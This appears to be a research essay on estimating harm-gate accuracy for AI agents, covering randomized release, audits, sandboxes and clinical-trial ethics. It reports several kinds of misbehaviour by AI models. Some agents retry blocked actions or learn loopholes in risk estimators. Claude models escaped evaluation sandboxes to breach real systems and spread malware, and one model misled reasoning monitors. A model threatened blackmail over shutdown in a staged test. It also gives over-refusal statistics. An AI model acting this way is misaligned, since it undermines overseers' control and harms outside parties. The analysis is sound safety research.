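Weighted estimates become much noisier when a run contains several flags. Suppose each of 100,000 runs would contain three flagged actions, and the gate releases each flag independently with 5% probability. The chance that it releases all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Only about 12 or 13 runs will show what the agent does with no gate, and each has a weight of 8,000. If 40% of ungated runs cause harm, the estimate will be about 40,000 harmful runs, give or take 18,000. With ten flags per run instead of three, each fully released run would have a weight of about ten trillion.

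The weight of 8,000 arises only when the operator estimates what would happen with no gate at all. Even then, the operator can avoid it by making one random draw per run that turns the gate off for the whole run 5% of the time. About 5,000 runs then go ahead ungated, each with a weight of 20, and the standard error falls from 18,000 to about 900. But every dangerous action in those runs also goes ahead, and about 2,000 of the runs end in harm.

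Randomizing one decision per run limits the danger. The gate can release the first flagged action with 5% probability and block every later flagged action as usual. Each release has a weight of 20, but the resulting estimate covers only what happens when the first flagged action goes ahead and the gate handles the rest of the run. It doesn't measure the accuracy of later flags or the behaviour of an ungated agent.

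To cover later flags, the gate can select the first, second or third flag at random at the start of each run, then release only that flag, with 5% probability. Each of the first three flags then has a one-in-60 chance of release, so its weight is 60.

| What the gate randomizes | Weight | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag separately | 8,000 if it releases all three | The agent with no gate |
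| The whole run | 20 | The agent with no gate |
| The first flag | 20 | Releasing the first flag, with later flags blocked |
| One of the first three flags | 60 | Releasing one flag, with the others blocked |

In the last design, the second and third flags come from runs where the gate has already blocked something. The agent might have proposed different actions if its first flagged action had gone ahead, so the harm rate for later flags applies only to gated runs. Flags after the third can never be released, which violates positivity.

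Before the draw, the operator also has to decide how long to follow the run and which harms to attribute to the release. An action that leaves the safe set may do no visible damage until twenty steps later. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that actions which are each permitted can combine into an unacceptable result. A run can therefore cause harm without any of its actions being flagged, and releasing flagged actions would not reveal that harm. Measuring recall for whole runs also requires checking the outcomes of unflagged runs.

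A small probability of harm per action can also add up over a long sequence. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* analyses an agent that has repeated opportunities to break a safety constraint. If the chance of a violation is at least ε each time, whatever has happened before, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this lower bound reaches 63% after 100 opportunities. A threshold that seems strict for a single action may therefore allow far too much risk over a long run.

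### Repeated attempts

An agent that repeats a blocked action raises its chance of getting through, as a thief does by retrying a stolen card, but the agent can try far more often. At a release rate of 5%, 20 independent draws give a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one lets the action through. An agent can make 20 attempts in seconds just by retrying after errors, without intending to defeat the gate.

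Separate draws for each attempt also produce wrong weights. Suppose an agent makes up to 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of release, and stops when one succeeds. The propensity of the harmful result is then 64%, so its weight should be 1.6. An analyst who uses the 5% release rate in the log will give each such run a weight of 20, about 13 times the correct weight.

All attempts to achieve the same effect must therefore share one draw, just as Stripe made one draw per checkout session. Payment attempts are easy to group by session, but an agent can try to delete the same folder with a command, a script or the file manager. The gate should therefore link the draw to what the action affects, such as a folder, recipient or permission, rather than to the wording of the command. It can, for example, compute the draw from the task's identifier, the affected resource and a secret key, so that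 every attempt produces the same number and the agent can't predict it.

The draw must also cover any new runs or helper agents that the agent starts for the same task. If the gate doesn't match two attempts that have the same effect, the real release rate will be higher than the logged one. Operators can check for this by counting how often a harmful effect occurs in tasks whose first draw resulted in a block.

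An agent can still correct itself under a shared draw. A safe revised action that the predictor no longer flags goes ahead without a draw. If the predictor flags the revised action for the same effect, the original decision still applies.

### New versions, copies and late harms

Estimates from released actions apply to the agent that proposed those actions. Suppose 80% of an agent's flagged actions are deletions, 10% of which are harmful, and the other 20% are uploads, 50% of which are harmful. The predictor's precision is 18%. If a new version of the agent has flagged actions that are 40% deletions and 60% uploads, precision rises to 34%, even though the predictor and the two harm rates haven't changed.

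The operator can correct for the new mix without further releases, because the log records the type of every blocked action. With 800 released deletions and 200 released uploads from the old version, each deletion gets a weight of 0.5 and each upload a weight of 3. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 500. But the correction assumes that deletions are as dangerous as before. If the new version makes backups before deleting, only new releases or some other evidence about its actions can show how much the danger has changed.

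Releasing blocked actions can change the agent. An agent that remembers earlier runs, or that developers train on successful ones, may learn that repeating a blocked action sometimes works. It may also learn which descriptions of an action receive low scores. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. Keeping released runs out of the agent's training data and memory would remove one way to learn such loopholes, but the agent could still learn them from unflagged actions that caused harm.

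Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake. If 1,000 copies read the same malicious web page and all propose the same upload, a gate that releases each action with an independent 5% probability will release about 50 of them. Those 50 outcomes provide less evidence than 50 independent ones would, and the harms may all occur within a minute. For groups of m related releases with a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the effective sample size is the number of releases divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 1,000 releases in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 95. A harm budget should limit releases from the same cause as well as the total.

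Copies of an agent can also interfere with each other. If the gate releases one agent's change to a shared settings file, other agents may fail because of it, including agents whose actions the gate blocked. Comparing released runs with blocked runs would then understate the harm from releasing. Randomizing whole groups of agents that share files avoids this, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare.

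Some harms appear too late or too far away for the log to capture. An agent might expose a password that a thief uses six months later, or add a security flaw to software that another company installs. Payment companies know roughly how long to wait for disputes, but an agent's operator may have no comparable limit on how long to wait for harm to appear.

An agent's success at its task is a poor substitute for these outcomes. Of the 420 AttriGuard runs, 13 passed the ordinary task check even though the agent had not produced the result the user authorized. Ahad and colleagues also asked three models to regenerate single decisions from recorded runs, then replayed the original later steps. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the regenerated action usually had a different immediate effect from the original, but the task usually still passed. The model still called the intended tool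 in 22 of the 23, so a log of tool names alone would not have shown the change in those 22.

### What guardrail studies have measured

Dai and Wang (2026) report one of the larger comparisons of agents with and without guidance in *AGENTGUARD*. They derived 15 rules from records of past failures and gave the relevant ones to a coding agent before it acted. The agent attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour.

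| Result | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 207 of 300 (69.0%) | 80 of 300 (26.7%) |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0 of 300 | 58 of 300 (19.3%) |
| Completed the whole task correctly | 65 of 300 (21.7%) | 105 of 300 (35.0%) |

Abnormal behaviour fell by 42.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 33.0 to 51.7. Three reviewers judged what the agent had actually done, but they could see from the records which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced them. "Abnormal" covers unsupported claims in a final report as well as damage to files. AGENTGUARD adds instructions and doesn't block anything, so the experiment measures how guidance changes behaviour, not how accurately a gate identifies harmful actions.

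*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested guardrails that enforce fixed rules in code. Between 20% and 78% of runs without the guardrails broke at least one enforceable rule, depending on the setting. The guardrails prevent all such violations by construction. The study counted broken rules, so it doesn't show how many of the prevented violations would have caused harm.

A separate experiment by Ahad and colleagues shows how an analyst can draw the wrong conclusion from a guardrail's internal stages. They built 24 pairs of actions, such as a transfer to the person the user named and the same transfer to someone else, and ran each type of action 240 times. The guardrail, AttriGuard, compares each proposed action with a reference version that it generates with less influence from outside text. Exact matches pass automatically, while other actions can go to a stricter review.

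| Stage | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Reached review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked at review | 112 (66% of those reviewed) | 86 (85% of those reviewed) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1% of 240) | 87 (36.3% of 240) |

At review, the guardrail blocked unauthorized actions more often than authorized ones, but more than half of the unauthorized actions never reached review. Recall for unauthorized actions was 36% overall, but an analyst who looked only at reviewed actions would estimate it at 85%. Across all actions, the guardrail blocked a smaller share of unauthorized actions than of authorized ones, although the 95% interval for the difference, from 36 points lower to 15 points higher, includes zero. The researchers decided in advance which actions were authorized, so these results are based on their labels rather than on outcomes.

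They also found one reason some guardrails flag harmless actions. In all 24 cases, an action scored as more like an attack when a necessary detail, such as an account number, came from a legitimate tool's reply instead of the user's message. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one. A guardrail that relied on such a score could block many ordinary actions because the agent had looked something up.

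In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Uber that checks users' messages and an agent's final replies, but not the actions in between. They warn against treating block rates as error rates, because block rates don't show how many blocks were mistakes. Disagreement between an active policy and a new one running silently alongside it doesn't show which is wrong either.

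To estimate error rates, their team has a stronger model judge messages without seeing the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. The sample matters because both models can be wrong about the same message. Suppose the guardrail and the judge disagree on 200 messages and agree on 50,000. If reviewers check 500 of the agreements and find three errors, each represents about 100 errors in the full set, which implies about 300 shared errors. That is more than the guardrail could have made on the disagreements, even if it was wrong on all 200.

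Pal and colleagues report that the system wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block. The labels behind these rates mark whether an interaction falls within the agent's intended role. A request for a poem may be outside a ride-booking agent's role and still be harmless, so the rates don't measure how well the system predicts harm.

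None of these studies reports releasing blocked agent actions at random. The OSGuard and AttriGuard experiments on complete runs compared agents with and without a guardrail in test environments. This comparison can show how much a guardrail changes outcomes, and it could also help measure the predictor's accuracy if the guardrail scored every action in the unguarded runs without blocking any. Each flagged action would then have an observed outcome, but only the first flag in each run would occur under the same conditions as in a guarded run.

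## What evidence can replace a live release?

An operator that can't release flagged actions can still collect evidence about them. Experts can review a sample of the blocked actions, and a classifier that uses more compute can score the same actions. The operator can also hold an action while investigators learn more, run it in an isolated copy of the system, or count how often the gate flags people the operator knows are honest. None of these methods shows the outcome of a real release, so for each one the operator has to assume how the evidence relates to the harm that a release would have caused.

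### Expert review of a random sample

Suppose experts examine a random 400 of the payment gate's 100,000 blocked payments and judge 300 of them fraudulent. The gate's estimated precision is then 75%, give or take 4 points, and none of the 400 payments had to be released. If the experts are right, releasing them would have let through 300 frauds.

The experts see the record of each payment and anything else they can look up. That may be enough when the harm is visible in the action itself, such as a command to delete the only copy of a database, but not when the harm depends on something nobody recorded. If a thief and a cardholder abroad make payments that both score 87, an expert with the same log entries can't tell them apart any better than the gate can. If 80% of such payments are fraudulent and the experts have to answer yes or no, they may sensibly answer yes every time, which makes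 the estimated precision 100% instead of 80%. If they instead give each payment an 80% probability of fraud, the average is correct.

Experts, like human reviewers of flagged payments, may also defer to the gate. Hiding the scores and mixing in some allowed actions reduces this problem. Using several experts doesn't remove the errors they share. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the same warning about supervisors of AI agents.

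When there are too many cases for people to read, an AI model often chooses which ones they see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a review at Anthropic. One of the company's Claude models searched the chats and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke misuse. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

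Staff read all 62, so that result has no sampling error. If the other 30 came from the 378 flagged exercises, up to about 35 of those 378 transcripts could still be concerning, even though staff found none in the 30. Reading flagged transcripts shows how often the model raised a false alarm, but staff would need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to learn how much misuse it missed.

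### Correcting cheap labels with a better audit

Experts are slow, so an operator might have a cheap judge, such as a language model, label every blocked action and then use experts to measure the judge's errors. Let N be the number of blocked actions, J the judge's label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and A the label from a more careful audit. S is 1 if the action is in the audit, and q is the probability of its being chosen, which the operator sets and logs. The corrected harm rate is

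(1/N) Σ J + (1/N) Σ S(A − J)/q

The estimate is the judge's harm rate plus the weighted mean difference between the audit's results and the judge's. This is the doubly robust estimator, with the judge as the outcome model and the audit result in place of the outcome.

Suppose the judge labels 60% of 10,000 blocked actions harmful. Auditors review a random 400 of them and find a harm rate 15 percentage points lower than the judge's on those cases. Subtracting this difference from 60% gives a corrected rate of 45%, or 4,500 harmful actions instead of 6,000. Both rates used to calculate the difference must be measured on the same 400 cases. If the judge labeled 62% of them harmful and the auditors 47%, the corrected estimate would still be 45%, whereas the audit alone would give 47%.

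The size of the error bars depends on how often the auditors and the judge disagree. If the auditors reversed 70 of the judge's "harmful" labels and 10 of its "harmless" ones, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and a 95% interval would run from 41% to 49%. The audit alone would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so using the judge's labels reduces the error about as much as 160 extra audits would. If the auditors and the judge disagreed on more than about 27% of cases, the audit alone would give a more precise estimate.

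The weights matter when auditors check some kinds of case more often than others. Suppose they check 300 of the 6,000 actions the judge called harmful and 100 of the 4,000 it called harmless, so the weights are 20 and 40. They reverse 88 labels in the first group and 6 in the second. The weighted estimate is 6,000 − 88 × 20 + 6 × 40 = 4,480 harmful actions, or 44.8% of the total. Without weights, the net 82 reversals in 400 checks would lower the judge's rate of 60% by 20.5 points, to 39.5%.

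### Checking the auditors

This correction moves the estimate towards the auditors' judgement, which may differ from what would have happened. Auditing 4,000 actions instead of 400 would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred on the wrong number if auditors tend to mistake unusual actions for harmful ones.

To estimate real harm, the operator needs to know how often auditors are wrong about actions with known outcomes. Suppose it gives them 100 allowed actions that caused harm and 400 that didn't, without revealing which are which. The auditors call 80 of the 100 harmful, and also 40 of the 400. If h is the true harm rate among blocked actions, the audit rate should be

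0.8h + 0.1(1 − h)

Setting this equal to the audit's 45% gives a true rate of 50%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%.

The calculation assumes that auditors make the same errors on blocked actions as on allowed ones, which is doubtful. Harmful actions that got past the gate are probably subtle, while harmless actions that it blocked probably look suspicious. Auditors might recognize 95% of the harmful blocked actions but also misjudge 30% of the harmless ones. If they then labeled 45% of blocked actions harmful, the true harm rate would be only about 23%. Without outcomes from some flagged actions, the operator can't tell which error rates apply.

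### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Some published figures for AI safeguards measure agreement with another classifier. In October 2026, Anthropic gave such figures for self-assessment, a system in which Claude notes any potential harm in a conversation immediately after responding. The system flags conversations for investigation but doesn't block them. According to Business Today, self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 identifies 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. The share rises to 94% for high-priority conversations, with a false positive rate of 1%.

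Self-assessment's 78% is its true recall only if the costlier classifier is always right. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the costlier classifier flags 1,000 of those and nothing else. Self-assessment finds 780 of the 1,000. If it finds none of the other 1,000 harmful conversations, its true recall is 39%. But if it also flags 1% of the 99,000 conversations that the costlier classifier didn't flag, those 990 apparent false positives could in principle all be harmful, and its recall would be 89%. The true recall is probably nearer 39%, since two classifiers tend to miss the same cases.

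Precision can be low even with a false positive rate of 1%, as with Stripe's 0.1%. In this example, self-assessment flags 1,770 conversations, and the costlier classifier flags only 780 of them, or 44%. If the costlier classifier flagged only 100 conversations in 100,000, that share would fall to about 7%.

Developers can avoid relying on a second classifier by writing test cases whose correct labels they know. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic trained and tested on synthetic prompts to detect questions about nuclear weapons. It caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and raised no false alarms. These results measure accuracy on prompts that resemble the training set, but real users may word their questions differently or conceal what they want.

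### Traffic from people known to be legitimate

If an operator knows that everyone in a group is legitimate, every flag on their actions is a false alarm. The operator can then measure the false positive rate for that group without a dangerous release.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Each model was in effect both predictor and gate, because it judged the request and could refuse it. All the requests came from defenders, but the models refused 291 (12.2%). The refusal rate was 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

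It isn't clear how many of these were outright refusals. The paper's count also includes deflections and answers too generic to be useful. Scale AI, which carried out the study, published a summary titled *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*. In it, however, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that unhelpful answers would raise the total.

The refusal labels came from software that searched responses for phrases such as "I'm unable to". Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found 70 refusals. The software had counted 100, including 35 that the researchers rejected, and had missed five. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are upper bounds.

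That conclusion depends on how the team chose the 200 responses it checked. Subtracting the 15-point difference from 12.2% would give a negative refusal rate. A simple random sample of the 2,390 responses would have contained about 24 refusals by the software's count, but the check contained 100, so the team probably sampled refusals more heavily. If it drew 100 responses at random from each of the software's two categories, an estimated 65% of the 291 responses counted as refusals were real refusals, as were 5% of the other 2,099. The corrected total is about 294, or 12.3%, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% to 16%. On that assumption, the original figure is about right but is not an upper bound.

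The refusal rate varied widely with the request. Models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests with a statement that the work was authorized, but 13.7% of the same requests after the team reworded them to remove it. Other legitimate users with a different mix of tasks could therefore see a very different overall rate.

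The three models date from 2024, and newer systems respond to flags differently. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes separate classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to another Claude model, so a flag no longer has to end in a refusal.

Data from legitimate users also can't show whether the false alarms are worth accepting. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a competition team. An attacker could send the same request. If one in five people who sent it were attackers, refusing everyone would turn away four legitimate users for each attacker stopped, but we can't estimate that proportion from the students' requests. A predictor that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on legitimate traffic. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*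 that Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

For the payment gate, the false positive rate among all honest customers would be enough to fill in the outcome table. With H again the number of flagged payments that are fraudulent, the false positive rate f is (100,000 − H) / (990,000 − H), so

H = (100,000 − 990,000f) / (1 − f)

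Suppose the gate flags 2.2% of payments from customers whom the company has verified over many years. If that rate holds for all honest customers, H is about 80,000 and precision is 80%. But the predictor probably scores long-standing customers as safer than new ones. If the rate among all honest customers is 5%, H is about 53,000 and precision is 53%.

### Delay and quarantine

Holding a flagged action gives investigators time to find facts that the gate didn't have. A bank might hold 1,000 randomly chosen flagged payments for two days and contact the cardholders. Suppose 700 say they didn't make the payment, 150 confirm that they did, and 150 don't reply. If all the answers are true, precision is between 70% and 85%.

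The answers may be false, though. A thief who controls the victim's phone number can confirm a fraudulent payment, and a cardholder who has forgotten a subscription may deny a genuine one. The bank can check some confirmations by letting those payments proceed and waiting for disputes.

Other evidence appears only if the action happens. A held payment, like a blocked one, leaves no charge to dispute, so two months without a dispute are weak evidence that the payment was legitimate. A longer delay helps only if the missing facts would emerge whether or not the action went ahead, as when a cardholder discovers that a wallet is missing.

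Delay also causes problems. An honest customer may buy elsewhere, and Campbell and colleagues point out that defenders in the middle of an attack don't have time even to reword a refused request. An operator can hold an AI agent's outgoing email or software change until someone has examined it, and Lu describes this kind of pause for human review as one possible control. But the system may change in the meantime. If an agent proposes to delete a file at noon and another program starts using that file an hour later, a reviewer who looks in the evening will judge a more dangerous deletion than the one the gate blocked.

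### Do sandboxes contain what they test?

A sandbox is an isolated environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it. The operator copies the system as it was when the gate blocked the action, lets the action proceed in the copy and records what happens. A live release gives only one outcome per action, but the operator can repeat a sandbox run many times. The operator can also start again from the same state with the action blocked, and so estimate how much harm the gate prevents as well as how accurate the predictor is.

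The operator has to know that the sandbox is isolated before relying on the result. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes several sandboxes that were not. The company had given Claude models exercises that required them to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the environments.

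A review of 141,006 runs found six in which models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new software to check it for malicious code, so the company's testing system had also failed to contain what it tested.

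Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate depends on how many of the environments had an open connection and on the tasks in the exercises, so it isn't the failure rate of sandboxes in general. The first search also missed some transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

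The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July had not noticed the intrusions. An analyst who recorded only the damage inside the sandbox would have counted these runs as harmless.

Leaks matter especially when an operator uses a sandbox to test a harm predictor, because the sandbox then runs the actions that the predictor rates most dangerous. If each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking, running 10,000 flagged actions will expose the outside world to about ten of them, which a harm budget should include.

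Lu recommends keeping protective controls outside the boundary under test, so that an evaluator can relax the safeguards inside it without removing them. A separate verifier should check that the outer controls work. The outer controls can be much simpler than the agent they contain, since a network rule can block the public internet regardless of the agent's plan. But once an agent has changed another organization's system, shutting the agent down may not undo the change.

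When a test needs a live connection, even a correctly configured environment doesn't prevent outside harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions online.

The breaches gave Anthropic some actions with known harm on which to test its monitors. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers in the coding product Claude Code would have blocked two. Three incidents is a very small sample, since a classifier that misses 63% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. Other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning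 led them to classify the environment as simulated. An AI judge that relies on an agent's own account of its actions could make the same mistake.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents. Recorded incidents have real outcomes, but they include only harms that someone noticed.

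### When a simulator is too unlike the world

Some harms can't occur in a well-isolated sandbox. An email that leaks a customer's medical records harms nobody if the recipient doesn't exist. A simulated shop with no thieves can't show whether a payment is fraudulent. The people who build a simulator decide which harms it can produce, so an action that causes no damage there may still be dangerous.

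An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, raised this concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

An Anthropic experiment shows how recognizing a test can affect the result. According to The Insider's Russian news report *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 an email assistant in a staged scenario, where it learned that the manager who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never blackmailed the manager, but patterns in its internal activity corresponded to the ideas "fake" and "invented". When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes threatened the manager. The suppression may have changed more than the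 model's awareness of the test, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would blackmail a real person.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent more willing to cause damage. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, but Mythos 5 had also described its environment as simulated while it was attacking real ones. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the simulation.

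Without further evidence, an operator therefore can't treat the harm rate in a simulator as an upper or lower bound on the real one. The operator can check the simulator by running allowed actions through it and comparing the results with what really happened. If the simulator reproduces only 30 of 50 known harms, the operator can correct for the missing 40% with the same equation used for the auditors. The correction again assumes that the simulator works as well for blocked actions as for allowed ones. If the gate has always blocked messages to outside addresses, for example, the operator has no real outcomes to check the simulated recipients against.

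## Can it be acceptable to let flagged actions proceed?

An operator may try expert review, sandboxes and simulators and still not know what the blocked actions would have done. Letting a random sample of them proceed would show this, but people would then suffer harm that the gate could have prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how bad the harm could be and who would suffer it.

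### Arguments for and against release

Blocking can also harm people. If a gate blocks 100,000 payments a month and 80% of them are fraudulent, the other 20,000 are honest. A court that detains someone who would have returned for trial takes away that person's liberty and gains nothing. People who are wrongly blocked or detained never agreed to it, and they can rarely prove the predictor wrong.

A predictor whose accuracy has not been measured may be blocking actions without protecting anyone. New York held the Baxstrom patients because it considered them dangerous, but only about a fifth of them later committed a recorded assault. Regulators can't easily detect this kind of failure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for example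 if the people a court denied bail would not have reoffended.

In some settings, the irreversible harm comes from acting on the prediction. After a cardiac arrest, doctors predict whether a patient's brain will recover. If they expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests models without randomizing these decisions. It compares the models' predictions with real outcomes where those are certain, and elsewhere with experts' guesses about what would have happened.

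Better estimates can also prevent later losses, because they show which blocks are unnecessary and provide examples for training the next model. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% by using their evaluation method to set its acceptance rate. They needed randomly approved loans to check that method. But the profit goes to the lender, and an operator's gain is a weak reason to let other people bear losses.

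The first objection to releasing a flagged payment is that the company has been warned. A company that releases a payment scoring 95 is acting against its best judgement, which isn't true of one that processes a payment scoring 49, even if that payment proves fraudulent. If the victim of a released payment asked why it went through, the company would have to say that it wanted to test its model.

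A supporter of release can reply that a warning deserves weight only to the extent that the predictor is accurate, and that accuracy is in doubt. This is a good reply for an untested predictor, but it weakens as results come in. Once 24 of 30 released payments have proved fraudulent, the company can no longer claim not to know that the next flagged payment is probably fraudulent too.

The people at risk are often third parties. Manapat explains that when a thief buys a television with a stolen card, the cardholder disputes the charge and the card processor takes the money back from the shop, which has already sent the television. Shops accept losses from the 10,000 frauds that score below the threshold as part of a system that also brings them 890,000 honest sales. Supporters of releasing flagged payments can point to those existing losses, but 80% of the released payments would be fraudulent,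 which is a bad deal for the shop. The operator gets most of the benefit.

Opponents argue that when the possible harm is extreme, better measurement could never justify allowing even one such harm. A supporter might answer that an unmeasured predictor could be missing catastrophes, but those would be among the actions it didn't flag, which already proceed. Letting flagged actions proceed mainly reveals which blocks were unnecessary, and an unnecessary block is rarely as bad as a catastrophe.

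### Two studies of untreated patients

A medical example compares a grave prediction with a milder one. CIN III is a severe abnormality of cervical cells that can become cancer, so doctors normally remove it and seldom learn whether it would have done so. In a New Zealand study that *CIN III lesions and regression* describes as unethical, doctors left 92 women with persistent CIN III untreated. Cancer developed in 31% of them within ten years and in half within 30.

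The information was valuable because there is little other evidence on how often untreated CIN III becomes cancer. It had some value for patients too, since other studies suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of these lesions disappear without treatment, so some women have surgery they don't need. But the researchers got this information by withholding care from women when there was good reason to predict serious harm.

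Doctors handle the milder abnormality, CIN2, differently. In *Regression and progression rates of untreated cervical intraepithelial neoplasia grade 2*, Lycke, Kahlert and colleagues cite studies in which 50–60% of cases disappeared on their own. Many countries have therefore introduced active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the patient and can still treat her if the abnormality gets worse. Surveillance also produces outcome data, but the patient may benefit by avoiding surgery, and her doctors can step in before cancer develops. Most released payments and agent actions offer the person at risk neither a similar benefit nor a chance for someone to step in before the harm occurs.

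### What clinical trials require

Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random, much like randomized release. The usual ethical condition is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Freedman (1987) argues in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that most people had misunderstood this condition.

On the common reading of equipoise, called theoretical equipoise, the evidence for the two treatments must be exactly balanced. Hardly any trial could meet this standard. Each pair of patients adds as much evidence as any other, so the first result that favours one treatment upsets the balance.

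Freedman proposes clinical equipoise instead, which exists when the expert community disagrees honestly about which treatment is better. A doctor may strongly prefer treatment B, and want it for her own family, but still enrol patients if she recognizes that competent colleagues prefer A. He sets two conditions for an ethical trial:

1. Clinical equipoise exists when the trial starts.
2. The design makes it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will settle the disagreement.

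The first condition rules out trials of quack remedies that no expert supports, even under strong political pressure to test them. The second counts against trials so artificial that their results couldn't influence ordinary practice. Researchers should stop a trial when the evidence is strong enough that no open-minded expert who knew it would still favour the losing treatment.

Freedman argues that consent can't replace equipoise. If one treatment is inferior for a patient in the doctor's professional judgement, offering it violates competent practice even if the patient would accept it. He also rejects the suggestion that medicine needs an ethics that would justify conscripting research subjects.

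Franklin Miller and Howard Brody criticized equipoise for treating researchers as if they were their subjects' doctors. *In the Literature* (2004) describes a reply by Paul Miller and Charles Weijer, who argue that even an ethics centred on consent must recognize limits set by social standards and fiduciary duties (duties to act in another person's interest). Most gate operators have no doctor's duty to the people at risk, so Miller and Brody's criticism applies more strongly to them. But this doesn't make release easier to justify, because a stranger whose data an AI agent leaks has neither a trial patient's consent to take part nor the patient's chance of getting a better treatment.

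In 1979, a US national commission set out broader principles in *The Belmont Report*.

| Principle | What it requires of researchers | What it could mean for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed and voluntary consent, with protection for people less able to choose | Ask the people whom a release could harm |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, maximize benefits and minimize risks | Release no more than the question needs |
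| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Check which groups bear the losses |

The commission accepted that finding out what helps people can require exposing some of them to risk. It also noted that research can reveal dangers in accepted routine practices. Relying on a gate with no recorded errors is a practice of that kind. But the commission told researchers to reduce risks to those necessary for the research, and to ask whether they need human subjects at all. If research carried a significant risk of serious impairment, it wanted reviewers to be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, usually a likely benefit to the subject.

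The analogy has limits. The commission wrote about biomedical and behavioural research, and explicitly declined to make policy for social experiments because their problems may differ. It also defined research as work designed to produce generalizable knowledge, whereas a company may only want to check its own gate. Still, a release made for measurement isn't meant to help the person at risk, and that is the main reason research needs separate review.

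### When experts could disagree about a flag

For a gate, the two "treatments" are blocking and releasing. Let μ be the probability that an action is harmful, h the cost of the harm and c the cost of blocking a harmless action. Releasing costs μh on average, and blocking costs (1 − μ)c, so the two are equal when

μ = c / (c + h)

If a fraud costs $50 and a wrongful block costs $10, the break-even probability of fraud is 1/6, or about 17%. Releasing a payment with a 20% chance of fraud costs $2 more on average than blocking it, while releasing one with a 98% chance costs about $49 more. Competent analysts could easily disagree about the first payment. If the operator has chosen its threshold well, payments just above it are close to break-even, so equipoise is plausible for them.

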